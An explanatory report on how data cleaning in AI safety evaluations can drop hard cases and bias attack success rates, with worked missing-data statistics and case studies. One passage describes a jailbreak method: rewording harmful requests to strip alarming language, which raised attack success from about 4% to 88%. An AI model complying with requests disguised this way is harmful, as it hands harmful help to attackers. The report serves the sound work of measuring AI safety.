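# How data cleaning in AI safety evaluations can remove the hardest cases

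## Where safety evaluations drop cases

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does things that people would consider harmful, such as helping a user commit a crime. In most evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers collect prompts, give them to the model, grade each response as safe or unsafe, and publish the share that were unsafe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models, and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on such a pass-or-fail proportion.

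The denominator of a published rate often leaves out some of the cases the researchers began with. They remove duplicates, prompts in the wrong language, texts that are too long, runs that crashed and responses that nobody could grade. Most of these removals are justified, but if the discarded cases are the ones the model would have handled worst, the published rate makes the model look safer than it is.

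### From a prompt to a published rate

An evaluation pipeline collects test cases, filters them, runs them on the model being tested (the target model), grades its outputs, and aggregates the grades into a reported score. The grader, which many papers call a judge, can be a person or a simple program that searches for certain phrases, but most current work uses a second language model with written instructions.

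Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave unsafely in order to find its failures. A red-teamer may ask for something harmful outright, or may use a jailbreak, which is a rewording or an added text meant to get round the model's safety training. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts to which the target model responds unsafely. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the target model as *L* and the grader as *J*. The grader returns 1 if the response to a prompt *P* counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if it does not. With one response per prompt, the rate is

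$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(P_i);\, P_i)$$

It is easy to overlook *n*, the number of responses used to calculate a rate. Suppose a model responds to 200 prompts, and the grader manages to score only 180 of the responses and finds 30 unsafe. The unsafe rate is 15% if *n* includes the 20 unscored responses and 16.7% if it excludes them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rate ambiguously and omit its computation from the released code, so readers may be unable to tell which *n* a paper used. Readers also can't assume a common convention, since *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, concludes that the field still lacks a shared measurement language.

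### Before, during and after the run

A cleaning step is any rule that removes a case, a run or a score before anyone computes the result. Cleaning steps occur throughout the evaluation pipeline.

Safety evaluations can drop cases before the run, when prompts are selected. Some of these exclusions are choices of scope. For example, papers use different parts of HarmBench, a widely used 2024 collection of harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses 200 of its requests and leaves out two categories, one that depends on accompanying context and one about copyright. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) leave out only the copyright requests in one experiment, which leaves 300, and use the first 100 prompts in another. These choices are all documented, but "tested on HarmBench" refers to a different set of prompts each time.

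Filters that judge quality also make mistakes. The pipeline in *How I Aligned Your Model* produces harmful test and training prompts in many languages and uses a language model to vet each variant. In early versions, the vetting model sometimes described a variant as harmful in its reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict. This error caused most of the early rejections. When the team audited the pipeline's grammar check in German, most of the errors it flagged were false alarms.

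Removing cases at this stage can also affect later datasets. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found that 34 of the 59 from 2024 drew wholly or partly on older ones. Any cases dropped from the older datasets were also missing from the parts that the newer ones reused. Most of the datasets had no non-English prompts to drop, since 78.5% were in English only.

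Evaluations can lose cases during the run because of technical failures and limits. Providers limit how many requests they accept per minute, connections fail, and a model may reach the maximum response length set by evaluators before it has answered. The pipeline in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), which tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, tries to recover some of these cases by retrying requests after a rate limit or a connection failure. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attack methods against 25 models, and some of the runs never finished, partly because of odd faults in models and software and partly for lack of time. They argue that this does not harm their own result, which compares two graders on the same outputs. That seems right, but the argument would not apply to an attack success rate computed from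 the same incomplete runs.

After the run, evaluators drop cases that nobody can score or whose scores look wrong. Unusable responses can mislead a grader in either direction. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreaking study whose grader flagged as harmful some responses that consisted only of a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. The study's researchers filtered those responses out, which presumably made the attack success rate more accurate. A grader can also mistake gibberish for good behaviour, because it contains nothing a criminal could use. Leaving gibberish in may therefore make the model look safer than it is, as much as removing too many failures would.

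### The filtering in *Chain of Risk*

One study's pipeline shows how much of the data cleaning a reader can normally see. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fifteen reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, produce harmful material in that reasoning even when the final answer looks safe. Its prompts came from seven public sources: WildChat, PKU-SafeRLHF, JailbreakV, HarmBench, BeaverTails, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. Two language models graded both the reasoning and the answer on twenty safety principles, from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk), and a score of 4 or more on any principle marked the text as unsafe.

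Li and colleagues filtered the pooled prompts before running them, which left about 43,000. They used 41,000 for the main study and held back 2,000. An appendix describes the cleaning steps and gives the reasons for most of them.

| Cleaning step | What the paper gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompts | The rule | Number removed |
| Non-English prompts | The rule | Method of detecting the language; number removed |
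| Very short and very long prompts | The rule, and the reason: extreme length could make generation or grading unreliable | Both cut-offs; number removed |
| Near-duplicates (texts that a similarity measure scores above a chosen threshold) | The measure, and the reason: repeated templates would give some sources or jailbreak styles too much weight | The threshold; number removed |
| Malformed grader output | The required format, and the rule: reject or retry | Number rejected |

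The paper also omits the size of the pool before filtering and how many cases the filters removed from each of the seven sources. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, while HarmBench is a curated list of requests, so the same length rule could remove many cases from one and few from the other. The paper's text isn't enough to reconstruct the missing figures, but Li and colleagues link a repository of code and data, and a determined reader might recover some of them by rerunning the filters.

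How much the filtering matters depends on the result in question. The study's main finding is that, for all fifteen models, the average severity score was higher for the reasoning than for the answer. The filters removed whole prompts, so the reasoning and the answer were always dropped together. Only an unusual pattern of removals would reverse the comparison for every model.

The absolute rates are more vulnerable to filtering. Li and colleagues call it a leak when unsafe reasoning precedes a safe answer, and they report leaks on 0.02% of prompts for the model GPT-OSS-20B, or about eight of 41,000. If the filters had removed a thousand valid prompts and ten of those would have produced leaks (both figures are invented), the true number of leaks would be more than twice the reported one. For DeepMath-Zero-7B, which leaked on 3.05% of prompts, or roughly 1,250, ten more leaks would raise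 the count by less than 1%. A filter can distort the rate of a rare failure by removing only a few cases, and the failures that matter most in safety testing are often rare.

### Hard cases, broken items and silent removals

A hard case is a valid test case that the target model is more likely than average to fail. A broken item is a test case with faulty wording, a faulty environment or a faulty answer key, so failing it gives no information about the model. Evaluators want to keep every hard case and remove every broken item, but both show up as failures.

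Chouldechova and colleagues describe broken items among the 160 supposedly harmful prompts used in an earlier study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that one asked for something that would clearly violate the relevant OpenAI policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. A model that answered the harmless prompts was still counted as having failed. The attack success rate falls whether cleaning removes harmless prompts, which makes the rate more accurate, or hard cases, which makes it less accurate. A lower rate after cleaning is therefore not enough to tell which were removed.

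A removal is silent when readers cannot tell from the published report how many cases were removed and by what rule. *Chain of Risk* is partly silent, since it states most of its rules but omits the counts. Many evaluations have disclosed far less. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading models in mid-2024. Sixteen came with safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data. When data is undisclosed, outsiders cannot see what the developer collected, let alone what it removed.

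The word "hard" is also ambiguous, because papers use it for cases that are difficult for the target model, the grader or the human annotators. Here, a hard case is one that is difficult for the target model, but many cleaning steps filter cases by their difficulty for the grader or for people. The length filter in *Chain of Risk* partly does this, because one of its purposes was to keep out prompts that might make grading unreliable.

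A response can be hard for a model to grade but not for people. Emmerson and colleagues checked their two grading models against two human raters on a random sample of responses. One of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of them. It scored 78 of the 80 responses on cyber-attacks, loss of control and manipulation, but only 5 of the 15 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The human raters agreed about as well on those 15 as on the whole sample, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly) of 0.84 against 0.82. These agreement figures don't show whether the target models behaved any worse in the ten responses that the grader refused to score.

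Some material is hard for people to judge. Three annotators who scored 80 samples for Li and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.62 on whether the reasoning was unsafe and 0.68 on final answers. A rule that dropped every disputed sample would have removed a fair number of them, and not necessarily the ones where the model did badly.

Evaluations sometimes drop hard cases because people can't label them quickly enough. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that its team withdrew one dataset partly because the tasks were so complex that human annotation fell far behind. The team also rejected several datasets for being too easy, including two on which a screening model scored about 96%. Leaving out easy material makes the remaining test harder, which is the opposite of the problem this report examines.

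### Taking a sample

Evaluators also drop cases when they test on only part of an existing dataset. Beyer and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaking often do this, and they list studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They write that the usual reasons are limited computing resources, a wish to focus on harder examples, and the removal of low-quality prompts. They also report that many of these papers document the selection criteria and the chosen prompts poorly or not at all.

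The reason for using fewer prompts affects how the results change. A random sample taken to save money adds noise but does not bias the attack success rate. The noise is large. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if half of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Choosing harder examples raises the attack success rate, while dropping "low-quality" prompts could raise or lower it, depending on whether the prompts were broken or merely awkward. A reader who knows only that a paper used 50 prompts cannot tell how they were chosen, and a confidence interval does not help because it assumes that the sample was random.

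There are good reasons to use small samples. One popular attack, GCG, needs 256,000 forward passes (single computations of the model) for each prompt at its default settings, so many university groups cannot run it on full datasets. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they cite work in which 100 carefully chosen questions closely predicted models' scores on a general-knowledge test of more than 15,000. They object mainly to each group picking its own subset, because others then have to rerun every earlier method on that subset to compare results, which adds back computation that the small sample was meant to save. They would prefer full datasets or, failing that, small subsets that the makers of a dataset fix in advance.

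### The claim to test

Cleaning steps may remove hard cases more often than other cases, which would make published results too favourable. A given step has this effect only if the removed cases are valid, the target model is more likely to fail them than the cases that were kept, and there are enough of them to change the reported rate. Some of the removals described above fail one of these conditions, and for most of the others the published figures are too limited to tell.

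A paper can accurately state a filtering rule without showing the rule's effect. A reader who sees only "We removed non-English prompts" cannot know whether the filter removed fifty prompts or fifty thousand, or how the model would have responded to them. Some papers report more. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that models do not mention in their reasoning, includes "funnel" tables with the number of candidate biases that each filter dropped at each stage. Such counts show how much was removed, but not how the removal changed the score.

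*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used several language models to help filter its questions, which might have given models from the same families an advantage. To check for this, the paper compared 15 models from those families with three others on 2,345 questions. Two of the families scored higher, but the paper notes that both already had a reputation for strong safety training. Either that training or a favourable filter could explain the gap. The comparison also covers only questions that had passed the filter. Measuring how a filter changed a model's score requires running that model on a sample of the cases the filter removed.

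## When missing cases bias a score

The case against data cleaning has four steps:

1. Cleaning removes some of the test cases.
2. The target model fails the removed cases more often than the others.
3. The published failure rate is an average over the cases that remain.
4. So the published rate is lower than the rate over all the cases.

Almost every evaluation described so far removed some cases, but not every evaluation averages only the cases that remain. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese licensing exams for medical professions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong. Every model is therefore scored on the same questions, and none can raise its accuracy by declining hard ones. This rule suits an exam, but it would be a mistake to count refusals as failures in a test made of harmful requests, where refusing is usually the safe response.

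Evaluators have a much harder time showing that the model fails the removed cases more often, because nobody scored most of them. They usually have to infer it from the reason the cases were removed.

### The size of the bias

Let *Y* be 1 if the model fails a case and 0 if it doesn't, and let *R* be 1 if the evaluators keep the case and 0 if they drop it. The true failure rate is the average of *Y* over all valid cases, E[*Y*]. The published rate is the average over kept cases only, which is E[*RY*]/E[*R*]. The covariance of *R* and *Y*, which measures whether kept cases tend to be failures, is E[*RY*] − E[*R*]E[*Y*]. Dividing it by E[*R*] gives the error in the published rate:

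$$\text{published rate} - \text{true rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{E[R]}$$

Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 valid prompts, and a filter drops 40 of those failures along with 45 of the 900 safe cases. The published rate is 60/915, or 6.6%, but the true rate is 10%. In the formula, the covariance is 0.060 − 0.915 × 0.1 = −0.0315, and dividing by 0.915 gives an error of −3.4 percentage points.

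This error also equals the share of cases dropped times the difference between the failure rates of the kept and dropped cases. Here that is 8.5% × (6.6% − 47.1%). So a filter that removes 1% of the cases cannot move the rate by more than one percentage point, though even one point is a large error when failures are rare.

Survey statisticians use an equivalent formula, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018. As *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) presents it, the error is the product of three factors:

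$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between being recorded and having a given result, *f* is the share of the population recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. Meng applied the formula to survey data from about 2.3 million potential voters before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005, but it made the 2.3 million responses no more accurate than about 400 truthful answers from a random sample. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes Meng's summary of the problem: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

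In the 1,000-prompt example, ρ is about −0.38. By Meng's approximation, an estimate of the failure rate from the 915 remaining prompts is about as accurate as one from 76 prompts picked at random. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 8% and does not include the true rate of 10%.

### Random and non-random losses

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to go missing. Statisticians trace the three standard types of missing data to that work, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a faulty weighing scale.

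Data is missing completely at random (MCAR) if every case has the same chance of being lost. This happens in an evaluation when a connection fails at times unrelated to the prompts. The covariance between whether a case is lost and its score is then zero on average, so the missing cases make the published rate noisier but don't bias it.

Cases are "missing at random" (MAR) if the analyst knows which group each case belongs to and the losses within each group are random. The name is confusing because the chance of losing a case can still differ between groups, so the losses can follow an obvious pattern. If a scale fails more often on soft surfaces, the lost readings can be MAR as long as somebody recorded the surface each time. Suppose an evaluation uses 500 prompts from each of two sources, and the model fails 4% of one set and 16% of the other, or 10% overall. If a rate limit cuts off a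 random half of the second set, about 60 failures remain among 750 prompts, and the published rate is 8%. The evaluator can correct this by calculating a rate for each source and giving the two equal weight again. This requires knowing how many prompts came from each source before the losses, which is one of the figures missing from *Chain of Risk*.

Data is missing not at random (MNAR) when neither description fits, for example because the scale fails more often with heavier objects. A jailbreak might make a model produce long, garbled output that contains harmful instructions but that the grader can't read. The result itself then affects whether the case gets a score, so reweighting by source will not fully remove the bias. Missingness is called informative when it is connected with the results the missing cases would have had, and this kind is the hardest to correct.

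An evaluator cannot tell from the scored cases whether the losses were missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the MAR assumption "non-refutable" because the observed data is compatible with it whatever the missing results were. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, note that statisticians have used the term "missing at random" inconsistently. An evaluator who assumes MAR should therefore at least say which recorded facts are supposed to explain the losses.

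In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated all three types of missing data. Their framework uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, as designers of school tests do. For each setting, they generated 50 tables of 1,000 models and 1,000 questions. For MCAR, they deleted up to 80% of the answers at random. For MAR, they made the chance of deletion depend on an answer's position in the table. For MNAR, they picked some questions at random and deleted every wrong answer to them.

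A plain average would be too high under that MNAR rule. If the models answered half of all questions correctly and the rule applied to half the questions, their average would be 67%. Qu and colleagues report that their own method still ranked the models well and estimated the underlying scores accurately, while the established package mirt returned no results. But the rule applied to the same questions for every model, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when one model is missing a larger share of its failures than another.

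Their classification of refusals is also disputable. They list safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as data missing completely at random (MCAR), and describe such failures as external. But a model normally refuses because of what the prompt asks for, so refusals are among the least random losses in a safety evaluation. The same appendix later gives questions that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random (MNAR), which seems right.

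### Worst-case bounds

Evaluators who do not want to guess why cases are missing can still calculate how much they could matter. Manski gives the lowest and highest rates that are consistent with the data. The lowest counts every missing case as safe, and the highest counts every one as a failure:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid R{=}1)\,P(R{=}1) \;\le\; P(Y{=}1) \;\le\; P(Y{=}1 \mid R{=}1)\,P(R{=}1) + P(R{=}0)$$

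In the example, 60 of the 915 scored cases were failures and 85 cases are missing. The true failure rate must lie between 6.0% (60/1,000), if none of the missing cases were failures, and 14.5% (145/1,000), if all of them were. The gap between these bounds equals the share of cases that are missing, here 8.5 percentage points. It narrows only when a larger share of the intended cases is scored, so adding more prompts does not by itself reduce it.

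The published 6.6% lies close to the lower bound, as is typical when failures are rare. If the model fails few of the scored cases, counting the missing ones as safe barely changes the rate, while counting them as failures can multiply it. In this example, the published rate could be too high by at most 0.6 points but too low by as much as 7.9. So when failures are rare, the potential error from missing cases is mostly toward making a model look too safe. The actual error depends on what the missing cases were.

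The obvious complaint about such bounds is that they are often too wide to be useful. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that a single figure usually requires untestable assumptions about the missing data, whereas bounds do not. An evaluator can narrow the bounds by assuming more, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Suppose the evaluator in the example assumes that the model fails missing cases at most three times as often as scored ones. The upper bound then drops from 14.5% to 7.7%, which is below the true rate of 10%, because the model actually failed the missing cases about seven times as often.

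Some evaluations fill in missing answers with likely values instead of extreme ones. *GYROval* (2026), which measures the cultural values that language models express, leaves out refusals and unreadable outputs in its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that item. It calculates 48 versions of its results, which also vary how it handles duplicates and items with few valid runs. This is a useful check on whether the results are fragile, but it can't detect bias from unusual missing answers because it assumes that they were typical.

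### Upward bias and reversed rankings

Missing cases can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a filter on the original 1,000 prompts drops only 5 of the 100 failures but 180 of the 900 safe cases. The published failure rate is then 95/815, or 11.7%, instead of 10%. This kind of error would happen if an evaluator testing harmful requests discarded refusals as invalid answers, because most of the discarded responses would be safe.

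Missing cases can also reverse the ranking of two models if each model is missing different kinds of cases. In the table below, Model A is the model from the earlier example, and Model B fails 80 of the same 1,000 prompts. Model B is safer, but it is missing a random 5% of all its cases, while Model A is missing a large share of its failures.

| Model and losses | Failures dropped | Safe cases dropped | True rate | Published rate | Worst-case bounds |
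|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, failures lost more often | 40 | 45 | 10.0% | 6.6% | 6.0% to 14.5% |
| Model A, safe cases lost more often | 5 | 180 | 10.0% | 11.7% | 9.5% to 28.0% |
| Model B, random losses | 4 | 46 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% to 12.6% |

The two models' bounds overlap almost entirely, so the test did not settle which model was safer. A reader who saw only the published rates of 6.6% and 8.0% would not know this and would choose Model A.

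### Dropping cases because of what the model did

Filtering on prompts alone removes the same cases for every model, but filtering on responses can remove different cases for each one. This is because it selects on an outcome, meaning something the model did, such as refusing or ignoring the required format. Selecting on an outcome distorts comparisons even in a randomised experiment.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, use an imaginary civics class to show how selecting cases by something measured after treatment can bias a result. Researchers assign students to the class at random and later check who votes, but they look only at students who have little interest in politics after the class ends. If the class raised interest, the students who took it and still have little interest are unusually hard to engage.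 The uninterested students who didn't take it include some whose interest the class would have raised. Comparing these two groups could make the class appear to reduce voting even if it had no effect on voting.

In a real experiment, researchers showed people a short biography of a state supreme court judge and told a random half that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. Among all 1,182 people who answered the main question, the mention of Trump reduced support for keeping her in her post by 0.214 on a four-point scale. It appeared to increase support by 0.257 among those who saw themselves as ideologically close to her, and to reduce it by 0.460 among the rest. But participants had judged her ideology after reading the biography, and the mention of Trump made her seem more conservative. So the people who felt close to her were much more conservative in the half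 told about Trump than in the other half.

This mistake is common among trained researchers. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 adjusted for a variable that the treatment could have changed, or selected cases based on one. In about a quarter of the 75 studies, researchers dropped cases or analysed a subset based on such a variable.

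Missing cases can bias a comparison even when both conditions lose the same number. For example, evaluators might randomly assign 1,000 prompts to two versions of a model's instructions, 500 to each, and the model might fail 50 prompts under each version. Suppose the grader cannot read 25 responses from each version, so the evaluators drop them. If those 25 are all failures under the first version and all safe under the second, the published failure rates are 5.3% and 10.5%. The second version seems twice as dangerous, although the two are equally safe. If the evaluators had dropped prompts before assigning them, the comparison would have remained fair for the remaining prompts.

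A field experiment on election officials closely parallels scoring only the readable answers. As Coppock (2019) recounts, researchers emailed officials a question about voter ID laws under either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of those from white names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were. But the name had affected which officials replied, so this second comparison was between two differently selected groups.

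Refusals caused the same problem in an audit of bias in language models. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person, and another asked what action to take. Each set produced 360 responses. Before scoring, the team applied a common kind of filter that removed responses that contained phrases such as "I can't" or were under 50 characters.

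The filter removed 154 genuine refusals, all from Llama 3.1. In the first set, that model had refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. In the second, it had refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60. None of the seven scoring tools in the audit could detect this difference in treatment, because the refusals never reached them. A version of the filter that recognised straight apostrophes but not curly ones missed 20 refusals of North Korean prompts in the second set, which lowered the ratio of North Korean to American refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

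Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored everything, but this did not reveal the difference. Most of the tools that could tell biased responses from unbiased ones scored a polite refusal as unbiased. With Llama 3.1 as the grader, for example, the rate of biased responses in the first set was 2.38 times as high for North Koreans as for Americans. Adding the refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03, so the group that the model refused more often looked better treated than before. One word list, HurtLex, showed a larger gap, but only because it contained "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

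The covariance formula assumes that each response is either a failure or not, so it does not cover unequal refusal between groups, which is only visible across many responses. Restoring missing cases helps if the grader can recognise what was wrong with them. Otherwise, evaluators have to count refusals separately for each group, as Kashif and colleagues recommend.

### Unreadable verdicts in *AMEL*

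*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) is one of the few papers that include enough detail to show how far their missing results could change the conclusion. It tests whether a model that grades many items in one conversation is influenced by its own earlier verdicts. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 63 pieces of code, forum comments and meals. They judged each item in a fresh conversation and also after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Each combination ran ten times.

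Earlier verdicts changed the probability of a given answer by about five percentage points on average. The standardised effect, which divides the average change by its standard deviation, was −0.17. (Temkit interprets the minus sign as a shift towards "no". Under the paper's own definition of the score, a negative value after mostly "no" verdicts means fewer "no" answers, so the direction is unclear. The size of the effect is what matters here.)

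The parser, a program that looked for a yes or a no in each response, found neither in 5,965 of 84,088 responses (7.09%). The analysis excluded those responses without separating refusals from other unreadable text, a distinction that *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) makes. The parser failed on 9.71% of responses in fresh conversations, compared with 6.29% after mostly "no" verdicts, 7.38% after mostly "yes" verdicts and 6.96% after an even split. A statistical test ruled out chance as the cause of these differences. The study's main comparison is between fresh conversations and the others, so its two sides lost different shares of their data.

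Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 68% of the unreadable responses. The parser failed on 28.4% of Qwen's responses and 22.3% of Opus's, often because they were conditional answers that began with words like "This depends on". It failed on only 4 of 8,190 responses from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Temkit repeated the analysis without Opus and again got −0.17. This is some reassurance, but the check kept Qwen, the larger source of missing verdicts. Temkit also notes that the failure rate for Opus barely varied between conditions, but equal rates do not prove that the losses were harmless, as the example with 25 lost responses on each side shows.

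The most informative check was an adversarial imputation, which applies the logic of worst-case bounds to an effect. Temkit filled in every unreadable response with whichever verdict would shrink the effect most, then with whichever would enlarge it most. The effect was −0.025 in the first case and −0.32 in the second. So with 7% of the verdicts missing, the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice the published one. The range is this wide because the effect is only about five percentage points, smaller than the share of missing data.

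Temkit argues that neither extreme is plausible, since every missing verdict would have to push the result in the same direction. That is a fair argument, and the published figure is almost exactly in the middle of the range. But the missing verdicts were probably not typical. The effect was more than twice as large on items where a model's verdict varied between yes and no across fresh conversations (−0.36) as on items where it was always the same (−0.15). If the "This depends on" answers came mostly from items where verdicts varied, the missing data would have shown a stronger effect than the rest. This comparison also left out 1,308 of the 8,387 combinations because they had fewer than five readable verdicts from fresh conversations.

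The 7.09% figure also counts only responses that arrived. The full design required 8,190 responses from each model, or 98,280 in total. Daily quotas stopped the two Gemini models at 1,470 and 990, and Qwen3 30B fell 272 short after a computer's disk filled up. Coverage of the full design was about 79%, and the adversarial imputation excludes the responses that never arrived. Quotas have no obvious connection with the verdicts, so these losses are probably less worrying than the unreadable responses.

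Two other cleaning decisions changed the results. The original parser had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first. When Temkit replaced it with one that treated both answers alike, the effect on the data collected by then changed from −0.14 to −0.17. Temkit also had to decide which duplicates to keep, because two copies of the recovery program had run at once after the disk filled up and produced 2,186 duplicate results for Qwen3 30B. Keeping the first of each pair gave that model an effect of +0.10, which was not statistically significant. Keeping the last gave +0.22 and choosing at random gave +0.17, both significant. The effect across all twelve models was −0.17 whichever duplicates Temkit kept.

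## Removing duplicate prompts

The duplicates in *AMEL* were an accident, but duplicate prompts usually come from how researchers build datasets. They pool older collections that borrow from one another, and people who write harmful requests tend to reuse the same phrases. For instance, 25 of the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT dataset come directly from an older dataset, AdvBench.

Exact copies are easy to find. A program puts every prompt in lower case, strips out stray spaces and deletes any prompt that matches an earlier one. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because models sometimes respond very differently to prompts that look almost the same, and a filter compares only the prompts, not the target model's responses.

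### How filters find near-duplicates

The simplest filters count shared words. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a programmer's question about stopping a program, while "How do I kill a Python?" seems to be about a snake. They share six of seven words, so their similarity is 0.86. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would delete one of them, even if the evaluator had included both to test whether the model could distinguish them.

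Other filters compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or characters. For *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation tool, the developers removed repeats from their machine-written harmful prompts with a threshold of 0.5 on 3-gram overlap. Another measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and compares it with their lengths. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, dropped prompts that scored above 0.7 on it. The measures can disagree about the same pair, as these scores show:

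| Compared with "How do I kill a Python process?" | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, runs of three words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Python?" | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| "How do I kill a person?" | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With a threshold of 0.7, a filter that counts single words would keep the question about killing a person, but a ROUGE-L filter would treat it as a duplicate of the programming question. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also names the measure.

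Comparing every pair gets slow, since 43,000 prompts make about 925 million pairs. MinHash speeds this up by replacing each prompt with a short numerical signature:

1. The program splits each prompt into a set of words or n-grams.
2. A hash function turns every member of the set into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest.
3. The program repeats this with many hash functions, say 128, which gives each prompt a signature of 128 numbers.
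4. The share of positions at which two signatures agree is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity.

This works because every word in the two prompts has the same chance of getting the smallest number. The two minimums match only if the word with the smallest number is in both prompts, and the probability of that is the Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions, the estimate for the two Python questions would have a standard error of about 0.03.

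Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. It cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two prompts only if they agree on every number in at least one band, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-J^{r})^{b}$$

With 16 bands of 8 numbers, the filter would compare a pair with similarity 0.86 99.6% of the time, a pair at 0.63 31% of the time, and a pair at 0.5 6% of the time. Whether it compares a moderately similar pair therefore depends partly on chance, and rerunning it with different hash functions can leave a slightly different dataset.

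Word counts miss paraphrases, so some researchers use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Golchin and Wetter (2026) note in *Intent Laundering* that safety prompts often begin with the same words, which can make every pair score high, and they chose an embedding model that limits this.

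### Repetition in public datasets

Near-duplicates are worth removing for a good reason. If forty prompts make nearly the same request in nearly the same words, a model that refuses one will probably refuse them all, and the score then counts a single behavior forty times. Li and colleagues gave this reason for the near-duplicate filter in *Chain of Risk*.

AdvBench is the clearest example. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of its 520 prompts were nearly identical to another at an embedding similarity of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies, at 0.99. At 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with 16% of HarmBench prompts and just over 6% of a sample the same size as AdvBench from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The repetition also affects studies that use only part of AdvBench, because even a small random sample can easily contain several versions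 of one request.

For their own tests, Golchin and Wetter set the threshold at 0.9 and kept one random prompt from each group of duplicates. This kept all 200 HarmBench prompts but cut AdvBench from 520 to 207. On those 207, ten models had an average attack success rate of 3.86%. If the models would refuse all 313 deleted prompts, the rate on the full dataset would be 1.5%, and removing duplicates would make the models look more dangerous. That assumption is a guess, but a plausible one because so many of the deleted prompts are close copies of requests that models nearly always refuse.

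Filtering a dataset cannot add wordings it never contained. Golchin and Wetter argue that public safety datasets rely on overtly alarming language that real attackers would avoid. When they reworded the prompts to remove this language but keep the harmful aim, the average attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. StrongREJECT had a similar increase, from 3.54% to 88.06%, and the HarmBench rate went up from 10.55% to 79.10%. The test was stricter for the reworded prompts, because a response had to be practical as well as unsafe to count as a success. One weakness is that GPT-5.1 did both the rewording and the grading, although they also checked its grades against human ones.

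An increase that large means the models were reacting mostly to the wording. It also shows a risk of using embedding filters, which are meant to treat two wordings of one request as the same case. If one wording is blunt and the other is not, the filter may delete the only version the model would have answered.

### Minimal pairs

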